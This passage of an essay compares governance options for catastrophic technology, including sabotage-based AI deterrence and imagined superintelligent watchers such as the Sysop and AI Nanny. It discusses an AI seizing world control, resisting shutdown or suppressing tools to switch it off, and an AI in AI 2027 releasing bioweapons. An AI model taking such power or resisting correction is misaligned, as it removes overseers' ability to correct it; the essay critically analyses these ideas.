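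Governments can also risk everyone's lives without wanting to harm anyone. Before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the calculated risk was lower. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had shown a 1 percent risk that would take ten more years to resolve. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race to build superintelligence could accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

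### Forms that a global authority could take

Global governance doesn't require a world government. The main options differ in who enforces the rules and how they are likely to fail.

| Form | What it must detect | What it must be able to stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspection | Hidden weapons, laboratories and data centers | A member that breaks the treaty, before it gains an advantage | A government refuses to join, cheats or leaves |
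| International institution | The same things in every country | Any state, including the strongest | Members can't agree, or one faction captures it |
| Dominant power | Dangerous projects anywhere in the world | Any rival, quickly and without its consent | Rivals attack before it becomes dominant, or its rulers abuse their position |
| Mutual deterrence with nonproliferation | Rivals' attempts to build superintelligence, smuggled chips and stolen models | A rival's project before it is finished, and terrorists' access to AI | Someone hides a project, misreads a signal or no longer needs a large data center |

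For "safe first strike", Bostrom says the most obvious solution is to dismantle all nuclear weapons and let inspectors be as intrusive as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilds them. Inspections under such a treaty don't need to be perfect to deter a calculating government. If a country values secretly rebuilding its arsenal as a gain of 20 and getting caught in time as a loss of 30, it should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of getting caught is above 40 percent. But even if that chance is 50 percent, half of the governments that cheat anyway will succeed.

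The record of such treaties is mixed. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war could happen at any time and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. Bostrom adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. A government that discovers a new danger may also be unable to explain it to the others without revealing how to create it.

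Faster technological progress would leave even less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which everything that happened from 1925 to 2025 takes place in ten years, so the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Hendrycks and colleagues are especially doubtful about a voluntary halt to AI development. They argue that armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and that without verification each side would continue in secret. They see some promise in AI inspectors, which could examine a data center's code on site and report only whether the center was creating a forbidden model. This would be structured transparency for states, and governments that would never let foreign experts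 read their code might accept it.

Bostrom suggests that a global body could keep some nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rearm. The Baruch Plan, a proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear energy under international control, is a partial precedent. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists favored such proposals but had little influence by then. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a modern equivalent, an international consortium to lead AI development, but say policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

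A global governance institution has to be able to overpower its strongest member, so that member must give up its ability to resist before it knows how the institution will behave. If the member keeps that ability, the institution can enforce its rules only on weaker countries.

**A dominant power.** Bostrom says one superpower could meet the hypothesis's requirement for global governance by becoming so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. This could work much faster than a treaty because nobody else would have to agree. He isn't recommending this, and he notes that the hypothesis requires only the capacity to stabilize the world, even if that capacity isn't fully legitimate.

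The most dangerous period could be the one before the superpower becomes dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize a proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They argue that satellites could easily spot the facility, and they expect China to act before the project succeeded. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. These cases show that governments and thinkers take preventive attacks seriously, but they are weak evidence that a rival would strike, because the Soviet Union and China both got the bomb without being attacked.

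### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a world with several powers that hold one another back. They call their main idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed, and the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

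The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies read developers' messages and break into their phones to find out what they are building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data or the model, so that it performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling system or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the data center.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

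Hendrycks and colleagues believe states are already in this position, because sabotaging a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

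The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a government has to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence and act before the rival gets there. It may start a war over an ordinary data center if it acts too early, or find that deterrence has already failed if it waits too long. Training runs also often fail on their own, which the proposal presents as an advantage because it provides cover for sabotage. But a government that can't tell sabotage from a software bug may miss an attack meant to deter it, or retaliate for a bug.

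Deterrence also can't be relied on to stop terrorists, who may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose nonproliferation, a form of gated access backed by governments and modeled on controls on nuclear and chemical materials. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their models from theft, and AI companies would build in safeguards against misuse.

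Both parts of the strategy depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips. If the computing power required keeps falling as quickly as Barnett estimates, spies will have trouble finding a project, and chip controls won't stop a small group that needs only a few chips. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a period in which the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections, and they say it isn't meant to last for decades. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, deterrence can provide time to set up a stronger arrangement, but it leaves most of the semi-anarchic default condition in place.

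### How AI could create a world government or bind states to a treaty

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways rapid growth could lead to a world government. Major powers might agree to form one to manage the pace of change, or a single country or coalition might become so much stronger than everyone else that it would in practice be a world government.

The second outcome wouldn't require a war. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is twice as large today will still be twice as large in fifty years. The paper gives a toy example in which the growth rate keeps rising. The size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), and the leading country is one unit of time ahead. Its economy is then e^((t + 1)² − t²), or e^(2t + 1), times as large as the other's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. The other country falls further behind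 even though it follows the same path. Nobody knows whether growth after superintelligence would follow such a curve, and trade or the spread of technology could narrow the gap.

AI could also make promises between states much more reliable. Two countries might build automated armies that couldn't break a treaty, and let each other verify this. Or they could have independent "treaty bots" enforce the treaty. In the first-strike game, if A could prove that its forces were unable to attack first, B would have no reason to fear an attack and would do best to wait. But the proof would have to cover every weapon A had, including any hidden ones.

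A country could also make an unbreakable commitment on its own to retaliate after an attack, even if retaliating would hurt it too. This would make its threat more believable, but it wouldn't help if the country's weapons wouldn't survive the attack. AI delegates might also speed up negotiations, because they could exchange secrets that human diplomats would never reveal, then report only the final deal and forget everything else.

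Binding promises are dangerous when they turn out to be bad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such agreements could continue even after both sides regret them. A world government could use AI in the same way to preserve its constitution for an extremely long time, because it would have no competitors and could keep replacing its AI officials with fresh copies of the same loyal model.

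### The case against a world authority

Bostrom lists several objections to global governance. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, political progress could end, because the rulers might never allow anyone to try a better alternative. Today, people under a bad government can see how others live, and some can leave. A global body would also be further from the people it governed, so they might consider it less legitimate, and its bureaucracy might serve the public interest less well.

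The Effective Altruism Forum essay on Enlightenment values goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the danger. One reason it gives is that a government may not solve a problem even when it has the power to. Most states could tax carbon but subsidize fossil fuels instead, because small groups with a lot to gain have more influence than a large public that shares the cost. A world state could spread the cost of such favors over billions more people. It would also have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents. And since it would need better weapons than anyone else, it might search for black balls itself.

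Some of this goes beyond the narrow authority Bostrom has in mind, which is meant to let people go on inventing safely. The comparison with fossil fuels is also imperfect, since rulers can avoid most of the harm from a bad subsidy but might die in a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their personal risk is only partly reassuring, because Cold War leaders faced the same danger and still built up 70,000 warheads.

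The objection about power is harder to answer. A body strong enough to disarm any state could also ignore its own charter. Bostrom mostly leaves such problems aside. Dividing control among several states would make abuse harder, but it would also let one of them block action in an emergency.

The essay argues that moderate international monitoring of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk without a world state. Bostrom also recommends starting with limited measures, such as higher biosecurity standards worldwide. They disagree about whether such measures are enough. Bostrom expects them to protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

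### Cooperation on AI by October 2026

Governments have begun to talk about advanced AI but have not created any of these forms of authority. On September 25, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. In the first-strike game, such a channel could lower each side's estimate of the chance that the other is about to attack. But it doesn't let either country inspect the other's data centers or stop a dangerous project.

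Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers American companies, so it places no limits on governments.

Amodei had called for more in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too. A company can take that step alone, but global cooperation depends on governments, which still have no reliable way to check what their rivals are building.

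## Imagined futures that accept policing

Several authors have imagined an AI that watches over individuals, states and rival AI projects all at once, which governments can't yet do. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes one of the most powerful versions, the Sysop Scenario, in which a superintelligence becomes a kind of operating system for the Solar System and people can act on physical matter only in ways it permits. "Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer system.

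Yudkowsky presents the scenario as his personal opinion, and it takes up about four pages of a book-length work. The work is mainly about how to build a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that benefits people and doesn't harm them. Such an AI would decide for itself whether to become a Sysop.

### Why these authors want a watcher

Yudkowsky arrives at the Sysop by criticizing another imagined future. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), most people are software, and a "polis" a few meters across can hold trillions of them or more. Yudkowsky complains that Egan doesn't explain why everyone became peaceful once they were free, immortal and rich. One aggressor is enough to start a war, and twentieth-century weapons had moved well ahead of defenses.

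Yudkowsky then imagines that every new superintelligence founds its own polis, based on its own idea of what is good. Most of these superintelligences are harmless, but eventually one is an aggressor that consumes everyone who lacks a superintelligence's protection. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. The cards are similar to the balls in Bostrom's urn, which came 18 years later, except that each card represents an AI with particular goals instead of a technology. If each new AI had a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63 percent after 100 AIs and more than 99 percent after 500.

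Perfect defenses would create a different problem. The rulers of a "hell polis" could create and torture trillions of conscious beings, and nobody outside could break in to stop them. Yudkowsky would therefore want a Sysop even if no weapon could get through, so his argument doesn't depend on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He says he would lose his reason for favoring one if neither problem existed, or if a Sysop wouldn't help.

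The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) starts from a danger closer to Bostrom's. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, he argues that technology lets people cause more and more destruction with less money, education and intelligence. He asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists. He thinks regulators are too slow to prevent this, and that if the United States gave up a dangerous technology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity.

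Nobody knows how to build a Friendly superintelligence, so Goertzel doesn't expect one to solve the problem and proposes a less ambitious machine, the AI Nanny. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would keep the world safe for 200 years, a number he admits is arbitrary, while people worked out how to create something much more intelligent, and would then hand over control.

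In a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever. Such a Nanny would conflict with a premise of his earlier essay that permanent limits on new technology are undesirable. It would also come close to the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

### What the watchers could stop

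Goertzel gives the Nanny access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide. It also controls a huge number of robots and connects to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems. It has instructions to help end disease and involuntary death, which would presumably cover an engineered pandemic, and to prevent any technology that threatens its ability to do its job.

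This arrangement is the High-tech Panopticon with a single AI, the Nanny, in place of the freedom officers. The Nanny would still have to notice a plot and get a robot there in time to stop it. Even if it kept the yearly risk of a successful attack at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one successful attack during its 200 years in charge would be about 18 percent.

A Sysop would have an easier job because it controls matter directly. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines someone who dislikes interference and never notices the Sysop. He can do whatever he wants with the matter he owns, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky warns that the picture is far too human and "sounds like a child's fantasy", but it shows how interception might work.

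It also shows why false alarms would do much less harm under a Sysop. To prevent an attack, human police have to act on suspicion before it starts, so they may arrest someone innocent. A Sysop can wait until the harmful act and block only that. If it makes a mistake, somebody's machine fails to work, but nobody is imprisoned. This advantage depends on a degree of control over matter that may be physically impossible.

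Sysop enthusiasts disagreed about how well a Sysop would have to perform. In *Re: Sysop yet again*, a mailing list exchange from December 2001, one participant defended the goal of preventing 99.999 percent of bad events, but also considered a Sysop that could prevent only 10 percent. Preventing 10 percent of ordinary violence would be worthwhile, but 10 percent would be far too little against mass destruction. In the attack model, when everyone has access to the weapon and nothing is intercepted, 80 attacks succeed each year. Stopping 99.999 percent of them would bring the yearly risk of a successful attack below 0.1 percent, while stopping 10 percent would leave 72 attacks a year.

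Interception is much less explicit in the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes a civilization of 30 trillion people who live mostly on artificial worlds called Orbitals, along with superintelligent AIs called Minds. It has no laws, and people enforce good manners by not inviting offenders to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again.

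The philosopher Joseph Heath, writing in Sci Phi Journal, points out that slap-drones would make much of the criminal justice system unnecessary and cut reoffending to zero. But they don't prevent first offenses. In the worked example, 80 would-be attackers with access to a weapon each try once a decade, and 90 percent of attempts fail. If anyone who tried and failed also got a slap-drone, each of the 80 would have only one attempt, and they would carry out about eight successful attacks in total instead of eight every decade. This would help a great deal against a bomb that destroys one city, but would be almost useless against a pathogen that kills billions in a single release.

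The novels hint at stronger policing. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* (1988) where the hero explains that it is hard to get away with anything because everybody has a terminal, a personal communication device. Terminals would help the Minds find out who committed a crime, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. A Mind that runs an Orbital's factories, transport and communications could probably spot someone building a weapon, but Banks's account of the legal system doesn't mention such monitoring. The Culture has a reputation as a society protected by all-seeing machines, but his essay doesn't go that far.

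Banks describes preventive policing in one case. Someone who wants to play emperor on a less advanced planet may fly there in a private starship, but Contact, the section of the Culture that deals with other civilizations, can openly follow them and do whatever it considers appropriate to prevent harm. Banks says little about how the Culture would defend itself against the same person at home.

The Culture is also very spread out. A full Orbital holds up to 50 billion people, so losing one would kill at most about 0.17 percent of the population. An attacker would have to destroy 90 full Orbitals to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent. Losing even one would kill far more people than any catastrophe in human history, but civilization would go on. Distance provides some of the protection that would have to come from policing on Earth, though it protects less against a weapon that can copy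 itself and travel.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes 12 futures and invites readers to rank them, so he doesn't necessarily favor the ones he includes. Conn (2017) summarizes all 12 in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In four, an AI rules or guards humanity. In a fifth, called "1984", human officials run a surveillance state that bans some kinds of AI research.

The Gatekeeper has the narrowest job of Tegmark's AIs, which is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. This would stop the next card in Yudkowsky's deck, but its goal doesn't cover a pathogen made with help from this world's many robots with slightly less than human intelligence. Technological progress is also "forever stymied", so people may never discover some black balls, but that doesn't protect them from weapons they already know how to make.

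| World | What the watcher monitors | What it stops | Who could stop the watcher | Can people leave or object? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop Scenario | Physical action throughout human space | Harm without consent, including attacks and torture | Nobody, though it might change its own mind | They can refuse to become software, but can't leave its reach | Accepts policing |
| AI Nanny | The whole world, online and offline | Threats to life and to its own control | Nobody for 200 years, unless its makers keep a secret override | No exit; it should avoid acts that a strong majority would oppose | Accepts policing |
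| The Culture | Known offenders, and some people who leave | Repeat violence, and abuse of weaker societies | Probably other Minds | They can vote, break away or leave under supervision | Accepts policing of known offenders; doesn't explain what stops a first attack |
| Benevolent Dictator | Obedience to strict rules | Whatever the rules forbid | Probably nobody | Most people approve of it | Accepts policing, if the rules cover weapons |
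| Gatekeeper | Attempts to build superintelligence | A rival superintelligence | Probably nobody, since it prevents rivals | It leaves people alone in most other matters | Accepts policing of AI only |
| Protector God | Essentially everything | Whatever reduces happiness, if it can act unnoticed | Nobody | Many people doubt that it exists | Accepts policing, perhaps without knowing it |
| Zookeeper | The people it keeps | Whatever it chooses | Nobody | They can only complain | Policing without consent |
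| "1984" | AI research and the population | Forbidden AI research | The officials in charge | Probably not safely | Accepts policing of AI; other weapons depend on the officials |

### Watchers that are good by assumption

The Protector God and the Zookeeper are both essentially all-powerful, so either could protect people from the apocalyptic residual. They differ only in their goals, and as a result people are happy under the Protector God but feel like animals in a zoo under the Zookeeper. An author can therefore answer the third question, what stops the attackers, without addressing the fifth, what people give up for the protection and who controls it.

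Yudkowsky and Goertzel offer a reason to expect an AI to want good things, or at least to go on wanting them. They argue that power corrupts people because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI need not share this tendency because it has a different origin. Goertzel adds that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with greed.

This is a fair reply to people who imagine a machine behaving like a human dictator, but it doesn't show that the machine's original goals were right. An AI could follow its instructions perfectly for 200 years and still do great harm because its makers wrote them badly.

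Goertzel agrees that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution. He would tell the Nanny to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may have misunderstood its goals, but he sees that it could misunderstand this instruction too. He replies only "Oops" to an imagined critic who asks what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake.

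Goertzel has a better answer to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems in general would tend to seek resources and power. He replies that the argument applies to an AI that has to compete with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such competitors. But the Nanny would have to keep anyone from building a rival, so it would behave much like an AI that seeks power for its own sake, and people living under it might have trouble telling the difference.

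LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in building a Friendly AI. If they are right, Goertzel's plan loses its main advantage, that a Nanny should be much easier to build. His limit on self-improvement avoids one hard problem, keeping an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself, but people would still have to specify the right goals for an AI that controls the whole world.

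Its makers might also betray everyone else by adding a secret override. Goertzel thinks fear would discourage them, because anyone who suspected an override might kidnap and torture them for the password. This safeguard is alarming because, if the override existed, whoever extracted the password would control the planet. His other suggestion, to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, is much more promising, since many people could then inspect the system before it gained any power.

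Yudkowsky gives the programmers even less control. In his account, the AI, not the programmers, decides whether there is a Sysop, based on its values and the facts. If no single entity can be trusted with power, a Friendly AI should recognize this and leave room for several independent civilizations. This is sensible to want, but people would have to rely on the AI's own judgment of whether it can be trusted with power.

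In a March 2001 exchange, Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop changed in some unforeseen way over a very long time and needed correcting. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected to the suggestion that people might program it to shut down, because a Sysop would be a superintelligence making its own decisions. Another defender wrote in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* that a Friendly AI could change its mind if the arrangement turned out badly. That would fix mistakes the AI could recognize, but the change in the AI that worried Fehlinger might damage its ability to recognize them.

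The defender was answering a post from August 2001 that compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot. Its writer argued that a Sysop could guarantee security only by keeping everyone inside a finite space. While searching for threats, it might find one it couldn't handle, which could wipe out humanity because people had not been free to spread out. The defender replied that the Sysop would warn everyone it could. A warning isn't much use to people who have nowhere to go, so the objection is a good one against a Sysop that restricts expansion. Yudkowsky's own version extends to all of human space, which suggests that people could travel as long as the Sysop went with them.

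The Culture has better protection from a bad watcher than a world run by the Sysop or the Nanny, because it has a great many Minds, while the Sysop and the Nanny have no equals to restrain them. Banks says the few AIs that turn out with personality problems can choose between redesign, a more limited role and a restricted form of exile. Presumably the other Minds can enforce this. The protection works only if most Minds stay good and don't all share the same flaw.

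### Short lists of forbidden acts

A watcher seems less threatening if it enforces only one rule. *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, another message about the Sysop, describes a world where nobody can hurt anyone else without their consent. The writer asks what difference it makes whether a superintelligence enforces this rule by predicting what people are about to do or by having adjusted the laws of physics long ago.

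Comparisons between enforcement and the laws of physics were common. When a critic wrote that absolute enforcement was intrinsically evil, whatever the enforcer's nature, *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* replied by asking whether the laws of physics were evil too. Nobody resents gravity for stopping them from walking off a cliff unharmed, so perhaps nobody would resent a world in which guns don't fire at people.

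The Sysop's defenders compare its rule to a law of physics such as gravity, but they also say the Sysop could revise that rule. They can't fully rely on both points. If the rule is as fixed as gravity, nobody can correct a mistake in it. If the Sysop can revise it, people are living under a ruler whose decisions might change, and they have good reason to care about its goals.

One rule can also require a very large number of judgments. Almost everything people do carries some risk for others, including driving, starting a business and going out with a cold. The Sysop has to decide which of these risks count as harm, and whether someone who consented understood the danger. It also has other rules to enforce, including a population policy that may be wise but has little to do with violence. Yudkowsky worries that people who can copy themselves in seconds could divide the Solar System among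 so many people that everyone would be poor, so he suggests that nobody should create a new person without giving them a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power.

The Nanny's list is broader because the Nanny must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. These could include a pandemic weapon, a better AI or a tool for switching the Nanny off. Bostrom's hypothesis supports suppressing the weapon, but it doesn't justify protecting a particular ruler from replacement unless that ruler is the only thing preventing a catastrophe.

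A list of banned acts can also be too short, as with the Gatekeeper. A rule against every act of mass destruction could still be narrowly worded, but enforcing it would require monitoring as broad as the Panopticon's.

### Watching without human readers

No human officer looks through the data in the Sysop Scenario, and Goertzel doesn't give the Nanny a human staff to do it either. This removes the petty abuses that come with human officers. Yudkowsky hopes the Sysop's presence on Earth would be "utterly unobtrusive", so a person might go through life without ever feeling watched.

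With no human readers, a Sysop also has no human auditors. Unlike a system with structured transparency, it has no second party that could refuse it access, and people couldn't verify what it did with what it learned. The Protector God is the most extreme case, because it hides so well that many people doubt it exists, so they can't debate its decisions, let alone vote on them.

A hidden protector would also have a practical weakness, because it acts only in ways that let people feel in control of their own lives. It could make one bomb fail and let the builder blame a loose wire. But if every bomb failed for a hundred years, people would start to suspect that something was intervening. The Protector God might then have to choose between preserving people's sense of control and preventing an attack.

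Banks is more open about the intrusion. A slap-drone, which is a small sentient robot, follows a murderer everywhere and never leaves. Only offenders are given one, and everybody knows about it. Giving one to each of the 30 trillion people would also stop first attacks, but it would create a very different society, probably one few readers would want to move to.

### Abundance and the people it doesn't satisfy

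In the Culture, nobody is poor or has to work, so there is little reason to steal. People who want to rule others can do it in elaborate games or in virtual worlds so absorbing that players forget they are playing. The hero of *The Player of Games* says that very few motives for crime remain. Goertzel's Nanny would also work to end scarcity, and he expects people to have "a pretty good time" while they wait for it to hand over power.

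Abundance can reduce ordinary crime and make supervision easier to accept, but it is a weak defense against the apocalyptic residual. At Bostrom's figure of one in a million, the Culture would contain 30 million such people. Its education and medicine might reduce that number a thousandfold, but 30,000 would remain. Yudkowsky made much the same point about *Diaspora*, where freedom and wealth seem to have made everyone peaceful.

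Banks gives two reasons to doubt that a powerful authority can keep control, though he is writing about the rebels who founded the Culture. He says that a government that kills 100 rebels may find 200 or 300 the next day, which resembles Ćirković's worry that oppression creates attackers. He also says that the forces of repression have to win every time, while the rebels need to win only once. This asymmetry helps rebels who want freedom, but it also helps anyone who wants to release a pathogen. It is the central problem of preventive policing, because the Minds have to stop every such attempt.

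### Leaving, objecting and getting started

A right to leave would make almost any of these worlds easier to accept, but a watcher can't let people move beyond its reach if they can take the means of mass destruction with them. A colony that had escaped the Sysop could endanger everyone else, just as a single country that declines to police could.

Yudkowsky therefore lets people reject nearly everything about the new world except its police. Everyone can either become software, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay on "Old Earth" in a human body, permanently or while they think about it. But the Sysop remains on Earth too, to make sure nobody attacks others, starts a hell polis or creates an AI on a home computer to torment it.

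The Culture allows more freedom. Citizens can call a vote on any issue at any time, and when the main body of the Culture went to war with the Idirans, the ships and habitats that had voted against the war declared themselves neutral. Someone who leaves altogether loses access to the Culture's technology, and Contact makes sure they don't arrive in their new society with too great an advantage. This sensibly limits the threat from people who leave, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a weapon from memory with ordinary materials.

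Goertzel's Nanny covers the whole world, so nobody can move away to escape it. Its main concession is a strong reluctance to do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The Nanny has to predict what people would oppose, and the rule gives minorities no protection, since a large majority might be happy to see an unpopular religious group under constant guard.

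Yudkowsky and Goertzel say much less about the fourth question, what stops states. A working Sysop would presumably disarm them, since it could block a missile as easily as a laser. Reaching that point is harder. Yudkowsky thinks a Friendly AI should become superintelligent as fast as it can, and in his scenario it then spreads microscopic machines across the Earth before offering anyone a choice. A government that saw this coming would have strong reason to attack the project first. Goertzel says that installing the Nanny would require either one group acting without asking permission or far more cooperation between the great powers than exists today. He expects cooperation to become easier as leaders come to understand the risks.

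### Proposals to watch laboratories

Recent proposals tend to focus on the people who build AI instead of watching everyone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is well known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's July essay proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

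Like the Nanny, this policy is meant to provide time, though about 14 years instead of 200. It would leave human institutions in charge, so people could still correct mistakes or end the policy. The drawback is that those institutions would also have to enforce it.

*Article IX*, part of a draft treaty on AI, gives an example of what closer monitoring might look like. An international body would place its own auditors inside selected high-risk organizations, including some that used to do AI research and others whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden work. The body's reports would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. This would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera around their neck, because most people would never meet an auditor.

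Both proposals are policies for real governments, and neither would be enough on its own to secure an imagined world. They would slow the arrival of more dangerous AI, but they wouldn't stop someone from using an existing model to make a pathogen. Spreading power more widely would make it harder for one company or country to take control of everyone else, but auditors would have to inspect more places, and thieves would have more places to steal a model from.

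## Imagined futures that refuse universal policing, and what they rely on

Several authors accept that technology may let small groups kill huge numbers of people, but still oppose surveillance of the whole population. They rely instead on better defenses, guarded access to dangerous tools, a halt before superintelligence, or more careful choices about what to invent. Whichever they choose has to prevent catastrophe without such surveillance. Auditors in AI laboratories might delay superintelligence, for example, but people would still need protection from the tools that already exist.

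### Making attacks fail

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without handing more power to a central authority. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". His approach resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the condition that safety shouldn't depend on good people being in charge.

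Buterin quotes a description of Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of what he wants to avoid. He mainly objects that the danger often comes from central authorities themselves. He suggests that virus research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, though scientists still dispute this. He also criticizes the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

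He describes the alternative in a short story set in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and wastewater monitoring has already helped stop two potential pandemics. When a third virus spreads further, people update their pocket air testers to recognize it within a day of scientists sequencing it. Any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine within weeks from open instructions. About 60 percent of people follow the basic advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Two months later, the disease, which might have been five times worse than Covid, has disappeared.

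The story involves a lot of monitoring, but the sensors detect viruses, not the people who make them. Buterin doesn't say whether anyone released the virus, and the defenses would work in much the same way if someone had.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027* gives an AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. In that ending, the AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, near the top of his range of 10 to 20.

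Buterin says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would lower that number to between 0.7 and 1. A tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. His claim about measles therefore holds only near the top of his range.

The total also depends on every layer working. The table below uses a simple epidemic model and an invented pathogen that each patient would otherwise pass to 10 people. It assumes that nobody changes their behavior further as the disease spreads.

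| Defenses | Reduction in transmission | New infections per case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three work | 18-fold | 0.56 | 100 initial infections lead to about 225 in total |
| No immune boost | 12-fold | 0.83 | 100 initial infections lead to about 600 in total |
| Clean air covers only half of transmission | 7.2-fold | 1.39 | About half the population catches it |
| No early testing | 6-fold | 1.67 | About two thirds of the population catches it |

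A modest gap in the defenses can turn a small outbreak into a pandemic, because an outbreak grows once each case causes more than one new infection on average. If only the richer half of the world has filters, they might not be enough to protect even the people who have them.

The defenses also do less for people infected at the point of release. If a release infected a million people directly, the model predicts 2.25 million cases in total, even with every layer working. That could be one of the worst attacks in history, but still far below Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths.

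Buterin argues that a high chance of its attack even partly failing would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking, though he doesn't promise a clean victory if it did. The argument is reasonable for an attacker with a lot to lose, but the apocalyptic residual might try anyway, so defenses against them have to stop the attack itself. However, a human plotter would probably be a much weaker opponent than the superintelligence in *AI 2027*.

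### Whether anyone would build the defenses

Buterin summarizes his approach as "armor the sheep" instead of "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that armor is better when it is available. But he argues that society deals with murder by hunting murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armor, and he would choose between the two approaches case by case.

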